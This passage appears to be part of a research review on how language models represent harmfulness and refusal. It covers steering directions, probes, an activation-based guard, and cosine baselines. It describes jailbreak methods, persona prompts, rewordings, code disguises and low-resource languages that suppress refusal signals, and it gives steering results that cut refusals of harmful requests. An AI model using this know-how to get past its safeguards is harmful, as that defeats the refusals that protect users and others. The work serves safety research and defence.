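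*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) later used the same task to test a harmfulness direction in two newer models and found weaker results. Steering reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It seemed to reverse 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but when the researchers matched the steering strength and added a random direction as a control, the harmfulness direction reversed no replies and pushed them towards "safe". The paper therefore bases its causal claim on the Qwen result. In a third model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.16, but this evidence is only correlational.

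In the other steering experiments, the refusal rate was the share of replies containing a stock phrase such as "Sorry". A reader of the online summary asked whether the refusal rate in this task meant the share of "No" replies. If so, the reader argued, steering with the refusal direction had failed to produce refusals, because a model that replies "No" to a yes-or-no question has answered it. That would count against the claim that the direction controls refusal.

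The researchers confirmed that they had counted "No" replies. They said "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. They left open whether models have any representation of the idea of declining to answer. They expected that if the prompt didn't prescribe the two replies, steering would make the model sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

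The objection doesn't overturn the main result, because the two directions still had opposite effects on the reply. But the task tests only the refusal direction's effect on one word, which is much narrower than refusal. Other evidence suggests that such directions can affect more than the opening words. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with directions for different kinds of refusal, the reasons it gave for refusing changed too.

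### Using the harmfulness signal as a guard

Zhao and colleagues also built a classifier, *Latent Guard*, that labels a request by whether its activation is closer to those of harmful or harmless instructions. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a newer version of the safety classifier that Arditi and colleagues used. On persuasion attacks that had gotten past Qwen2's refusals, they report that Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 17.8%. On the other kinds of attack, Latent Guard did about as well as Llama Guard or better.

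All the persuasion requests were harmful, so a guard that labelled everything harmful would have scored 100%. But Latent Guard also did particularly well on harmless requests that models had wrongly refused, which such a guard would have mislabelled. Together, these results are good evidence that the activations contained information about harm that the model's reply did not reflect. As with any probe, they don't show that the model uses that information.

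Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found something similar in three coding models. After harmful fine-tuning, the models complied with most harmful requests, but probes could still distinguish harmful requests from benign ones. The researchers trained a new probe for each version of a model, so, as they note, the result shows that the information survived but not that the original safety mechanism did.

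### Harmful requests in low-resource languages

Models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a language with little training data. This could happen because the models don't represent the request as harmful, or because they do but still don't refuse. Aziz and colleagues tested these explanations in 23 languages, using Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages such as English and Chinese, 78.9% in medium-resource ones such as Korean, and 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Yoruba and Khmer. Gemma's refusal rate fell least between high- and low-resource languages, from 94.5% to 70.3%, and Qwen's fell most, from 85.6% to 28.8%.

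Aziz and colleagues computed a direction from harmful and harmless requests in the ten high-resource languages, then scored requests in the other languages by their position along it. In most languages, including some in which the model seldom refused, the scores separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.85. They conclude that a complete absence of harmfulness information can't explain many of the failures to refuse. Their title makes the stronger claim that these are not failures of representation.

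That is too strong, because harmful requests also scored lower in low-resource languages. AUROC measures only how well scores rank requests within a language, so it can stay the same when all the scores fall. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. If English harmful requests score 6 to 8 and harmless ones 1 to 3, the model refuses all the harmful ones. If the scores in another language are 3 to 4 and −1 to 1, it refuses none of them, even though the AUROC is 1 in both languages. The failure here is one of representation, because the signal for harm is too weak in the second language even though it still separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

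The name of the direction also affects how surprising the finding is. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer at which removing the direction reduced refusal the most. Removing it there almost eliminated refusal in Qwen and lowered it to under 15% in the other two models, so it is a refusal direction by the test that Arditi and colleagues used. If we call it that, the finding is that requests in low-resource languages move the activations less far along the refusal direction and that the models refuse them less often. This is much less surprising than a model that recognises harm and fails to act.

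Adding more of the direction restored many refusals, although low-resource languages needed a larger multiple of it and some requests still got an answer. The researchers also trained a classifier to decide when to add the direction and when to remove it, calibrated with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language. With this method, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was 54.5 percentage points, compared with 33.6 and 6.8 for two earlier steering methods.

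In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) reduced the ambiguity by computing the harm and refusal directions from different labels. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and major Indian languages, in English and five Indian languages. For the harm direction, they contrasted malicious prompts with benign prompts written to match them and recorded activations while the model read the prompt. For the refusal direction, they contrasted the model's refusals with its compliant replies and recorded activations where it gave its verdict.

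The cosine similarity between the two directions, averaged across languages, was at most 0.10 in any layer. The highest value for a single language was 0.15, in Tamil. The harm direction was much the same in every language, with similarities of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages in layer 11 and 0.95 among the Indian languages. Differences in how the model represents harm are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap in refusal, although the strength of the representation may matter. The English direction was about one and a half times as long as the others, which fits the weaker scores that Aziz and colleagues found.

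Despite the low similarity, adding the harm direction at every step while the model wrote its reply restored refusal in 65% of cases where the model had complied with a malicious request. A random direction of the same length restored refusal in about 13% of those cases. Adding the harm direction made the model refuse only 4% of benign requests. When the harm direction was added once, while the model processed the prompt, it increased the probability of a refusal word for a few layers, but the effect had disappeared by the output.

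The refusal direction rarely made the model refuse, succeeding at most once in five trials, although it was a good indicator of whether the model had refused. This fits the earlier example of perpendicular directions, in which changing one affected the other in a later layer. The harm direction seems to act early in the network, because steering with it was much less effective after layer 12, while the change that accompanied refusal was largest in the last layers.

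The two directions also came from different positions in the text, which may account for some of the difference between them. Kompella and Mahajan ran the full set of experiments on only one model. They repeated part of the work on Qwen3-30B-A3B and again found a late component that promoted refusal and another that opposed it, but they didn't test whether refusal in that model develops over the course of the reply.

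### When the harmfulness signal is missing

Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal is sometimes absent when a model wrongly answers a request, so a monitor cannot always rely on it instead of waiting for the model to refuse. They used the two tokens from Zhao and colleagues and computed directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and separated in later layers. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper reports similarities of 0.05 to 0.17 in most layers, but elsewhere lists Qwen among the models in which the two directions are most entangled.

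They then computed directions from the first 32 tokens of the reply, using contrasts that come close to holding one factor fixed:

$$v_{\text{harm}} \propto \bar a_{\text{harmful, answered}} - \bar a_{\text{harmless, answered}}$$

$$v_{\text{refusal}} \propto \bar a_{\text{harmful, refused}} - \bar a_{\text{harmful, answered}}$$

The researchers obtained the harmful answers by ablating the refusal direction. At layer 27, the resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The better-controlled contrasts therefore show more overlap than the 0.1 measured from the prompts, at least in Qwen. The true overlap could be larger still, because anything specific to the harmful answers enters the two formulas with opposite signs and lowers the similarity.

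Chua and colleagues describe the same structure in five model families. However, they examined each model at the layer that scored highest on a measure that increases with the separation between harmfulness and refusal. Their results therefore show that each model tested has a layer where the two are relatively separate, but not that they are separate throughout the model.

Successful attacks on Llama affected the signals along these directions differently. Attacks that gave the model a persona left the harmfulness signal in place and suppressed the refusal signal. Attacks that reworded the request suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal, and attacks that disguised the request as code suppressed both. Once the model began its reply, the harmfulness signal became strong again for the persona and rewording attacks, and moderate for the code attacks.

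The rewording attacks are a problem for any simple reading of the refusal direction, because the direction was active at the end of the prompt and the model still answered. The paper attributes the success of attacks in general to suppressed signals, but the refusal signal wasn't suppressed here. Perhaps it was too weak to cause a refusal, or perhaps the direction partly reflects something else about the prompt.

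The findings of HARC and of Zhao and colleagues conflict less than their summaries might suggest. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* says only that "certain" attacks reduce the refusal signal without suppressing the harmfulness signal, and the persona attacks fit that description. Latent Guard also missed a quarter of the persuasion requests on Qwen2, so the harmfulness signal was not fully reliable even in the original study. Zhao and colleagues didn't report results for requests disguised as code, and the two groups used different model versions and measured the signals differently.

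HARC's results conflict with the broader conclusion in Zhao and colleagues' abstract, that a model's understanding of harmfulness is more robust than its decision to refuse. In HARC, attacks could make harmful requests look harmless in the model's activations as well as in its reply. The evidence is clearest for the code attacks, which looked benign at the end of the prompt in both Llama and Qwen. It is less clear for rewording, because one passage in the paper reports a moderate to high harmfulness signal in Qwen and another reports a negative one.

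Some researchers treat the separation as a weakness to remove. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *LLM-VA*, also found that the decision to respond and the judgement that a request is safe lie along nearly perpendicular directions, and they edit the model's weights to align them. Chua and colleagues use fine-tuning instead. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities of the activations with the two directions. For harmful requests, their training adds this penalty:

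$$\max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty is zero once both signals reach the target $m$. The formula doesn't make either signal depend on the other, so any link between them must come from raising both on the same requests.

Across four attacks, this training reduced the average success rate from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced it to 15.7% and 25.7%, so most of the gain came from training on refusals rather than from linking the directions. The penalty made a bigger difference to over-refusal. On XSTest, Llama wrongly refused 3.5% of requests, compared with 23.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. It helped least against the attack disguised as code, where the success rate in Llama fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The prompts for that attack had almost no component along either direction, so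 the penalty had little to amplify.

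## Moral judgement and refusal: how a shared representation is tested

A model may represent much more about morality than its refusals depend on. When it refuses to help someone embezzle money, it may be responding to a narrow signal of harm, or it may be using the same representations it uses to judge that theft is wrong. Moral judgement would be a good proxy for refusal only in the second case.

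*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, by Orion Reblitz-Richardson, investigates this in four open models: OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. It measures the angles between directions, tracks the directions through training, and swaps activations between requests. Much of the work goes into establishing what each measurement would give by chance.

### The directions under comparison

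The study represents moral content with three directions, each computed from a different dataset of morally loaded and neutral texts. In one pair of texts, a woman either returns the extra change a cashier gave her by mistake or counts her change. The study averages activations over the words of each text, and each direction is the difference in means between the morally loaded and neutral texts. The three directions span a three-dimensional *moral subspace*.

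The other two directions come from activations at the *decision token*, the template token just before the reply. The judgement direction is the difference between activations that precede approval and those that precede disapproval. The refusal direction contrasts requests the model refuses with requests it answers, although an appendix describes the contrast as one between harmful and harmless requests. These two definitions of the refusal direction could give noticeably different results, because OLMo refused only about 60% of a test set of harmful requests.

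### What counts as a low cosine

In OLMo, the refusal and judgement directions had a cosine similarity of 0.10. Whether that is low depends on the similarity expected between random directions, which we can calculate.

Take one fixed vector of length 1 and another that points in a random direction. If we rotate the axes so that the fixed vector lies along the first one, the cosine is just the first entry of the random vector. The squares of its $d$ entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The typical size of the cosine (its root mean square) is therefore:

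$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

OLMo's activations have 4,096 entries, like Llama 2's, so the formula again gives a typical chance value of 0.016. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same formula for its baseline. 0.10 is more than six times this value, so by this standard refusal and judgement look related.

But this calculation assumes that activations vary equally in every direction. At the decision token they vary mainly along a few, perhaps because the token itself is the same in every prompt. The *participation ratio* estimates how many dimensions they effectively use. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th of a set of perpendicular axes (the principal components), the ratio is:

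$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Four axes with equal variance give a ratio of 4²/4 = 4. If the variances are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100/52 ≈ 1.9, because most of the variation is along one axis.

The participation ratio was only 14.7 at OLMo's decision token, compared with more than 40 at the words of the request. For random vectors with the same uneven variances as the activations, this ratio replaces $d$ in the formula. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026) justifies this substitution in work on quantum computing. The typical chance cosine becomes 1/√14.7 = 0.26, about 17 times higher than before.

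The study's own null is the 95th percentile for random directions, so only one random pair in twenty would exceed it. The table compares this null with the two estimates of typical chance.

| Model | Typical chance, all dimensions | Participation ratio | Typical chance, effective dimensions | Study's null (95th percentile) | Observed cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.016 | 14.7 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
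| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.017 | 8.6 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.016 | 10.2 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.08 |

None of the observed values exceeds the null, so the test detects no link between refusal and judgement. The study also describes the directions in OLMo and Llama as actively separated, but this doesn't follow from the results. With a typical chance value of 0.26, roughly 30% of random pairs would be at least as close to perpendicular as OLMo's. The test could also miss a real similarity of 0.3.

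This affects other comparisons too. For example, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of 0.1 between their harmfulness and refusal directions, which might be no higher than chance if Llama 2's activations at the end of the prompt also use only ten or so dimensions.

Sometimes the null is so high that no result could exceed it. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a companion note on methods, describes this happening in Qwen, where a single entry accounted for 59% of the variance in activations on ordinary text. Random directions with matching variances therefore nearly all pointed the same way, and the null for their cosines reached 0.995.

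One remedy for dominant entries is to divide each entry by its standard deviation, which raised Qwen's participation ratio from 1.0 to 39. Another is to remove the dominant entries. In one test of how much of the refusal direction lay in the moral subspace, refusal scored higher than the comparison directions with the first remedy (0.20 against 0.10) but lower with the second (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). When the two remedies give conflicting results like this, Reblitz-Richardson recommends measuring at a different token or with a different prompt format instead of choosing between them.

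### Positive controls

The study also measured how much of the refusal direction lies inside the moral subspace. If $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span a subspace, the share of $\hat r$ inside it is:

$$f(\hat r) = \sqrt{(u_1 \cdot \hat r)^2 + \dots + (u_k \cdot \hat r)^2}$$

For example, the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) has a share of 0.6 in the plane of the first two axes. The share expected by chance again depends on how many dimensions the activations effectively use. For a three-dimensional subspace, it is about √(3/4096) = 0.03 if activations use all 4096 dimensions equally, but √(3/14.7) = 0.45 at OLMo's decision token, where the effective number is 14.7.

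A low share could mean that refusal has little to do with moral content, or that the test doesn't work at that token. A *positive control*, which runs the test on something that should pass, can distinguish between these explanations. The study uses the three moral directions as controls, leaving one out and measuring how much of it lies in the space spanned by the other two.

At OLMo's decision token, the controls, which were known moral directions, scored 0.40 to 0.47, no better than the null of 0.557 for random directions. A low score for refusal at this token would not show that refusal lacks moral content, because moral content would score low there too.

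The controls worked better when the moral subspace was measured over the words of a text. They scored 0.52 to 0.64, while the refusal direction scored 0.14, below its null of 0.26. But the subspace and the refusal direction come from different tokens, so the low score is only weak evidence that refusal has little to do with moral content.

The controls don't isolate morality either. A direction separating the assistant's voice from a neutral voice scored 0.51, just below the moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study has no clearly non-moral direction that would be expected to score high.

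*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested for this kind of specificity by training probes on a small base model for six areas of morality, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 among directions for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The moral directions therefore share something beyond the difference between distinctive and neutral text, but the comparison did not rule out emotional intensity as the shared factor.

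A low participation ratio doesn't always make a token unsuitable. At GPT-OSS's decision token the ratio was only 9.4, yet the positive control scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48. Running the control is therefore more informative than applying a cutoff to the ratio.

### When the two representations form

OLMo's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, so the study could track when each representation appeared. After 1,000 steps, the moral subspace had a similarity of 0.869 to its final pretraining form, and this rose to 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, lowering the similarity to 0.757, where it stayed through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

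For refusal, the study computed a direction in the base model from the same kind of contrast and compared it with the chat model's. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.155. Noise in the estimates can't explain such a low value, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly (reliability of 0.99 in both models).

The study repeatedly sets 0.999 for moral content against 0.155 for refusal, but these figures measure different things. The first compares checkpoints within pretraining, while the second compares the base model with the chat model. The precursor of refusal was also stable late in pretraining:

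| | Similarity to final base form during pretraining | Similarity between base and chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral subspace | 0.869 rising to 0.999 | 0.757 |
| Refusal direction | 0.93 rising to 1.0, late checkpoints only | 0.155 |

The fair comparison is 0.757 against 0.155, which is still a large difference and resembles what Du and colleagues found for truth and refusal. But the study doesn't report whether the base model's refusal direction can control refusal in the chat model, and a low cosine alone is not enough to determine this.

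The null for this comparison was 0.070, so the base model contains a weak precursor. This null is much lower than the 0.41 used for refusal and judgement, although both comparisons involve the refusal direction at the decision token. A null depends on what the researcher randomises as well as on the number of dimensions. This one may be lower because activations vary very little along the chat model's refusal direction, so random directions drawn with the activations' variances seldom line up with it. If so, 0.41 may be too high a threshold for refusal and judgement as well, and their cosine of 0.10 might exceed chance.

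### Swapping activations between matched requests

The more direct test is an *interchange intervention*, which replaces part of a model's activations on one input with the values from another. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats the term as a synonym for activation patching. The directional patching that Tigges and colleagues used on sentiment is the one-dimensional case. In general, if $x$ and $y$ are two inputs and $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace:

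$$a_x' = a_x + P\,(a_y - a_x)$$

If $a_x$ is (4, 2), $a_y$ is (1, 6) and the subspace is the first axis, the result is (1, 2), with the first entry from $a_y$ and the second from $a_x$.

The study used pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral character, such as planning how to embezzle an employer's funds and planning how to handle them honestly. It swapped activations within each pair and measured how far the activation at the decision token moved along the refusal and judgement directions. The *transfer* for a subspace is its share of the effect of a full swap:

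$$R = \frac{\text{effect of swapping only the subspace}}{\text{effect of swapping everything}}$$

In a first run on OLMo with 23 pairs, a full swap changed refusal by −0.0833, and swapping only the three-dimensional moral subspace changed it by −0.0282, a transfer (the second effect divided by the first) of 0.34. For judgement, the effects were 0.0459 and 0.0237, a transfer of 0.52. Swapping a random three-dimensional subspace had almost no effect on refusal (−0.0005), so the moral subspace does influence refusal despite the low cosine.

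A swap along the harm direction alone had an effect of −0.0261, nearly as large as that of the whole moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that almost all of the moral subspace's effect on refusal comes from harm. But removing the harm direction from the moral subspace still left an effect of −0.0133, or 47% of the whole subspace's effect. Both results are possible because the harm direction lies partly outside the moral subspace, so swapping along it also changes things outside that subspace. The remaining effect makes "almost all" too strong, although it was smaller than the study could reliably detect.

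The main experiment used 42 pairs, 19 of them new. It swapped progressively larger sets of moral dimensions, ordered by how much the differences between moral and neutral texts varied along each one.

| Moral dimensions swapped | Transfer to refusal (95% interval) | Transfer to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.59 |
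| 16 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.66 |

Beyond three dimensions, extra moral content continued to affect judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off near 0.33, the transfer for the harm direction alone. The study interprets this to mean that refusal in OLMo depends on harm, while judgement also depends on wider moral content.

The first row also shows that the component with the greatest variation had almost no effect on either outcome, so researchers shouldn't assume that the largest component matters most.

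The experiment gives better support for the claim that refusal uses little of this moral content than for the claim that it uses harm. The harm direction has a transfer of 0.33, so it leaves about two-thirds of the effect on refusal unexplained, assuming the effects roughly add up. The 16 moral dimensions leave 76% unexplained. Most of the difference between the paired requests that matters for refusal is therefore still unidentified.

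The difference between refusal and judgement is also statistically uncertain. In a direct comparison, the gap between their transfers was 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Resolving it would take about 140 pairs, by the study's estimate. The 19 new pairs were inconclusive on their own and provided no new data on judgement, whose figures come from a separate set of pairs.

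Transfer also measures changes inside the model, not whether the model refuses. In a test with requests of increasing severity, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most harmful ones, so it is a weak basis for conclusions about what makes chat models refuse.

### Llama disagrees and Qwen is unresolved

The first attempt on Llama, at layer 16, gave erratic results for refusal. Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, so its refusal signal had little room to rise. The same swaps moved the judgement direction consistently, which showed that the method worked. Swapping in harmless content lowered the refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had no clear effect at layer 16, which suggests that Llama's refusal was already determined by that layer. The study therefore repeated the test at layer 12 in both Llama and OLMo.

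| Model and layer | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to judgement | Harm direction alone, on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | Not given |
| Llama, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen | 0.54 | About 0.66 | 0.38 |

In Llama, moral content affected refusal about as much as it affected judgement, and considerably more than harm alone did. A broader measure of harm didn't explain this effect. A four-dimensional harm subspace captured 0.21 of the moral directions behind Llama's refusals, no more than the 0.24 captured by a similar subspace built from positive and negative sentiment.

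In Qwen, refusal seemed to depend on more than the harm direction, but the gap between refusal and judgement was 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25. The study had only 19 pairs, too few to tell whether Qwen resembles OLMo or Llama.

GPT-OSS has no interchange result. Its refusal and harm directions had a cosine similarity of 0.977 at the end of the instruction, but the two came from overlapping sets of requests, so they were bound to be similar. During the model's written reasoning, their cosine similarity fell to 0.49.

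On this evidence, moral judgement is a plausible proxy for refusal in Llama but a doubtful one in OLMo. The contrast depends on the layer, since the gap in OLMo was only 0.10 at layer 12. The models also differ in their data, architecture and training, so the results can't show why refusal would draw on wider moral content in only one of them.

### Geometry and causal influence can come apart

Llama had the lowest cosine similarity between its refusal and judgement directions, at 0.08, yet its refusal and judgement affected each other the most. Removing its refusal direction lowered accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. Removing the refusal direction at half strength lowered accuracy by 8 points but left the refusal rate unchanged at 90%.

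In OLMo, the influence ran the other way, from judgement to refusal. Ablating the judgement direction at one layer raised refusals of harmful requests from 62% to 74%, while ablating any of five random directions left the rate unchanged. Ablating the refusal direction had no detectable effect on judgement. Cosine can't represent one-way influence, because the cosine of $u$ with $v$ equals that of $v$ with $u$.

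The form of the intervention also mattered. Ablating OLMo's refusal direction at the same layer changed about half of its decisions, some to refusal and some to compliance, and raised the overall refusal rate to 78%. Editing the model's weights to remove a refusal direction eliminated refusals on the same test set.

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li computed a direction for a compliant persona, one that answers directly and doesn't withhold information. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the two were close to perpendicular. Yet steering towards the compliant persona took Llama from refusing nearly every harmful request to refusing almost none, and cut Qwen's refusals by about half. More than half of Llama's steered replies, though, were neither refusals nor harmful answers, and these were typically incoherent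 or off topic.

A steering vector can cancel much of refusal even if its cosine with the refusal direction is far from −1, provided the vector is long enough. Zhong and Li assume the cosine would have to be close to −1 when they argue that the persona direction can't simply be cancelling refusal. Steering with a vector $v$ moves the activation along the refusal direction by $|v|\cos(v, \hat r)$. With a length of 20 and a cosine of −0.18, the shift is −3.6, the same as from a vector of length 3.6 pointing directly away from refusal. Later layers can also turn a change in one direction into a change in a perpendicular one, as the work on representational independence showed.

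To test whether the effect depended on the persona direction, they removed the activation's component along it after steering. Refusals returned to about their normal rate in both models, while removing a random direction made no difference. In Llama, however, refusals recovered most when they removed the component at the same layer where they had just added it, which largely undoes the steering. The experiment shows that the persona direction can suppress refusal, but provides less evidence about how much it contributes when no one is steering the model.

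Zhong and Li concluded that the persona and refusal directions share more structure than chance because cosines with a single random direction were all below 0.05. That baseline treats every dimension equally. If the participation ratios (effective numbers of dimensions) that Reblitz-Richardson measured also hold at the layer Zhong and Li used, typical chance values would be about 0.31 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, so the observed cosines of −0.18 and −0.28 would be unremarkable. The cosines can't show whether the directions are related, but the steering results show that one affects the other.

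A larger study also found that cosine is a poor guide to such effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) steered four models along directions for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, and measured how steering each behaviour affected the other six. Across 1,176 measurements, the cosine between two directions had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of steering one behaviour on the other. Almost all of this correlation came from predicting whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. Cosine barely predicted the size of the change, with a correlation of 0.04 when signs were ignored.

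High similarity between vectors does not guarantee that steering with them will change behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports that vectors computed from different datasets for Qwen-3.5 9B had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them had no effect on the target behaviour.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim et al., 2026) measured side effects among 67 behaviours in three models. On behaviours held out from fitting, cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. For instance, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

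Ong and colleagues also developed a method that estimates how a steering vector changes as it passes through the layers. It predicted the sign correctly for 68% to 78% of the effects it ranked as largest. Cosine did nearly as well on its own top-ranked effects, at 66% to 75%, so it still gives some information about an effect's sign. Cosine was least useful for safety, where steering vectors with a higher cosine to the refusal direction did not tend to increase refusal more. A low cosine was also no evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

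## Emotion and refusal: a causal link and what carries it

Steering a model along an emotional dimension can change how often it refuses, even when that dimension is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, more weakly, in two Qwen3 models. Because they measured refusal rates, their result is better evidence of a link than any similarity between directions. The link could exist because the model uses some of the same representations for emotion and for deciding whether to refuse, or just because refusals contain words with a particular emotional tone.

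### Reducing emotions to two axes

Sun and colleagues used GoEmotions, a dataset of 211,225 texts labelled as neutral or with any of 27 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token of the texts with that label, then subtracted the average for neutral texts.

They then asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words from −1 to 1 on valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). Llama gave joy 0.90 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, anger −0.67 and 0.87, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60. To find a direction that matches each set of ratings, the researchers subtracted the average of the 27 emotion vectors from each one and reduced the results to their main principal components. They then fitted weights $\beta$ to the components by ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

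$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \|Z\beta - y\|^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|^2$$

Here $Z$ holds each emotion's position along the components, $y$ holds the emotions' ratings relative to their average, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The weighted sum of the components gives the axis. A last step makes the two axes perpendicular.

In Llama, the emotions' positions along the axes correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The first component alone reached 0.89 for valence, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. These correlations are high partly because the axes were fitted to the same 27 ratings. A better test used 44,728 English words that people had rated. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal axis explained about 5% of the variation in the human ratings. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on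 context, which single words lack.

Psychologists often arrange emotions in a circle, with valence along one axis and arousal along the other, and the emotion vectors formed a similar pattern. The circularity score is the points' average distance from the centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances. It was 4.08 in Llama, 3.13 in Qwen3-8B and 2.76 in Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score 2.83, so only Llama's score is much evidence of a ring.

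Other studies also find valence more easily than arousal. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an organisation by valence and arousal. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the first two components of their 171 emotion vectors correlated with human ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Arousal was again weaker in the open-model replication by van der Ben and colleagues, but they used only 9 stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the original, which may have made weak structure harder to find. The valence direction also changed from layer to layer. When Apertus processed its own stories, no two layers had valence directions with a cosine similarity above 0.49. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting new axes at every layer, but their main result still depends on arousal, which is harder to measure.

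### Steering refusal with arousal

Sun and colleagues added a multiple of each axis to the activations at every layer and token, then counted refusals with the WildGuard classifier. Without steering, Llama refused 86.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Raising arousal lowered this to 82.5% at a strength of 0.10, 59.5% at 0.30 and about 5% at 0.45. Lowering arousal, at a strength of −0.45, raised refusals from 20% to 86% on OKTest and from 8% to 86% on XSTest, two datasets they used to test for over-refusal.

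The results at strength 0.45 are hard to interpret because 29% to 71% of the replies under arousal steering were degenerate. A degenerate reply to a harmful request is neither a refusal nor an answer, so the 5% figure doesn't mean that Llama helped with the other 95% of requests. At strengths up to 0.20, fewer than 2% of replies were degenerate. The drop to 59.5% occurred at a strength between 0.20 and 0.45 and is the more useful figure.

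The Qwen3 models needed steering about seven times as strong. Qwen3-14B refused 89.5% of the HarmBench requests without steering, 67.0% at the highest arousal setting and 95.5% at the lowest, with fewer than 1% of replies degenerate. Arousal therefore affects refusal in this model without breaking its output, but the model still refused most harmful requests even at the highest setting. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate also fell to 67.0%, but 17% of its replies were degenerate.

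Valence had a less consistent effect. In Llama, lowering it by 0.30 increased refusals on XSTest from 8% to 55%, and raising it by the same amount reduced them to 2%, but the other tests showed no such clear pattern.

As controls, the researchers steered with nine random directions, and refusal stayed within two or three percentage points of its normal rate. Six of these controls support the claim that the effect is specific to the emotion axes. The other three are puzzling because they lay in the valence–arousal plane. A random direction in a plane has a component with an average size of $2/\pi \approx 0.64$ along any given axis. At a strength of 0.45, such a direction would move arousal by about 0.29, and a change of 0.30 along the arousal axis had lowered refusal by 27 points. The effect of valence would have to cancel the effect of arousal in all three controls to keep refusal flat. Sun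 and colleagues don't explain this result.

### Lexical mediation

Sun and colleagues propose that arousal affects refusal through the words that refusals contain, which they call *lexical mediation*. Llama began 83.4% of its refusals with "I", compared with 4.6% of its other replies. The phrase "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of refusals and in no compliant replies, which more often began with words such as "Here" or "Yes". The researchers identified 21 tokens that were common in one kind of reply and rare in the other.

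A model chooses its next token by comparing the final activation $a$ with an output vector $w_t$ for each token $t$. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the token's score is $w_t \cdot a$. Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of a steering direction $v$ changes the score by:

$$w_t \cdot (a + \alpha v) - w_t \cdot a = \alpha\,(w_t \cdot v)$$

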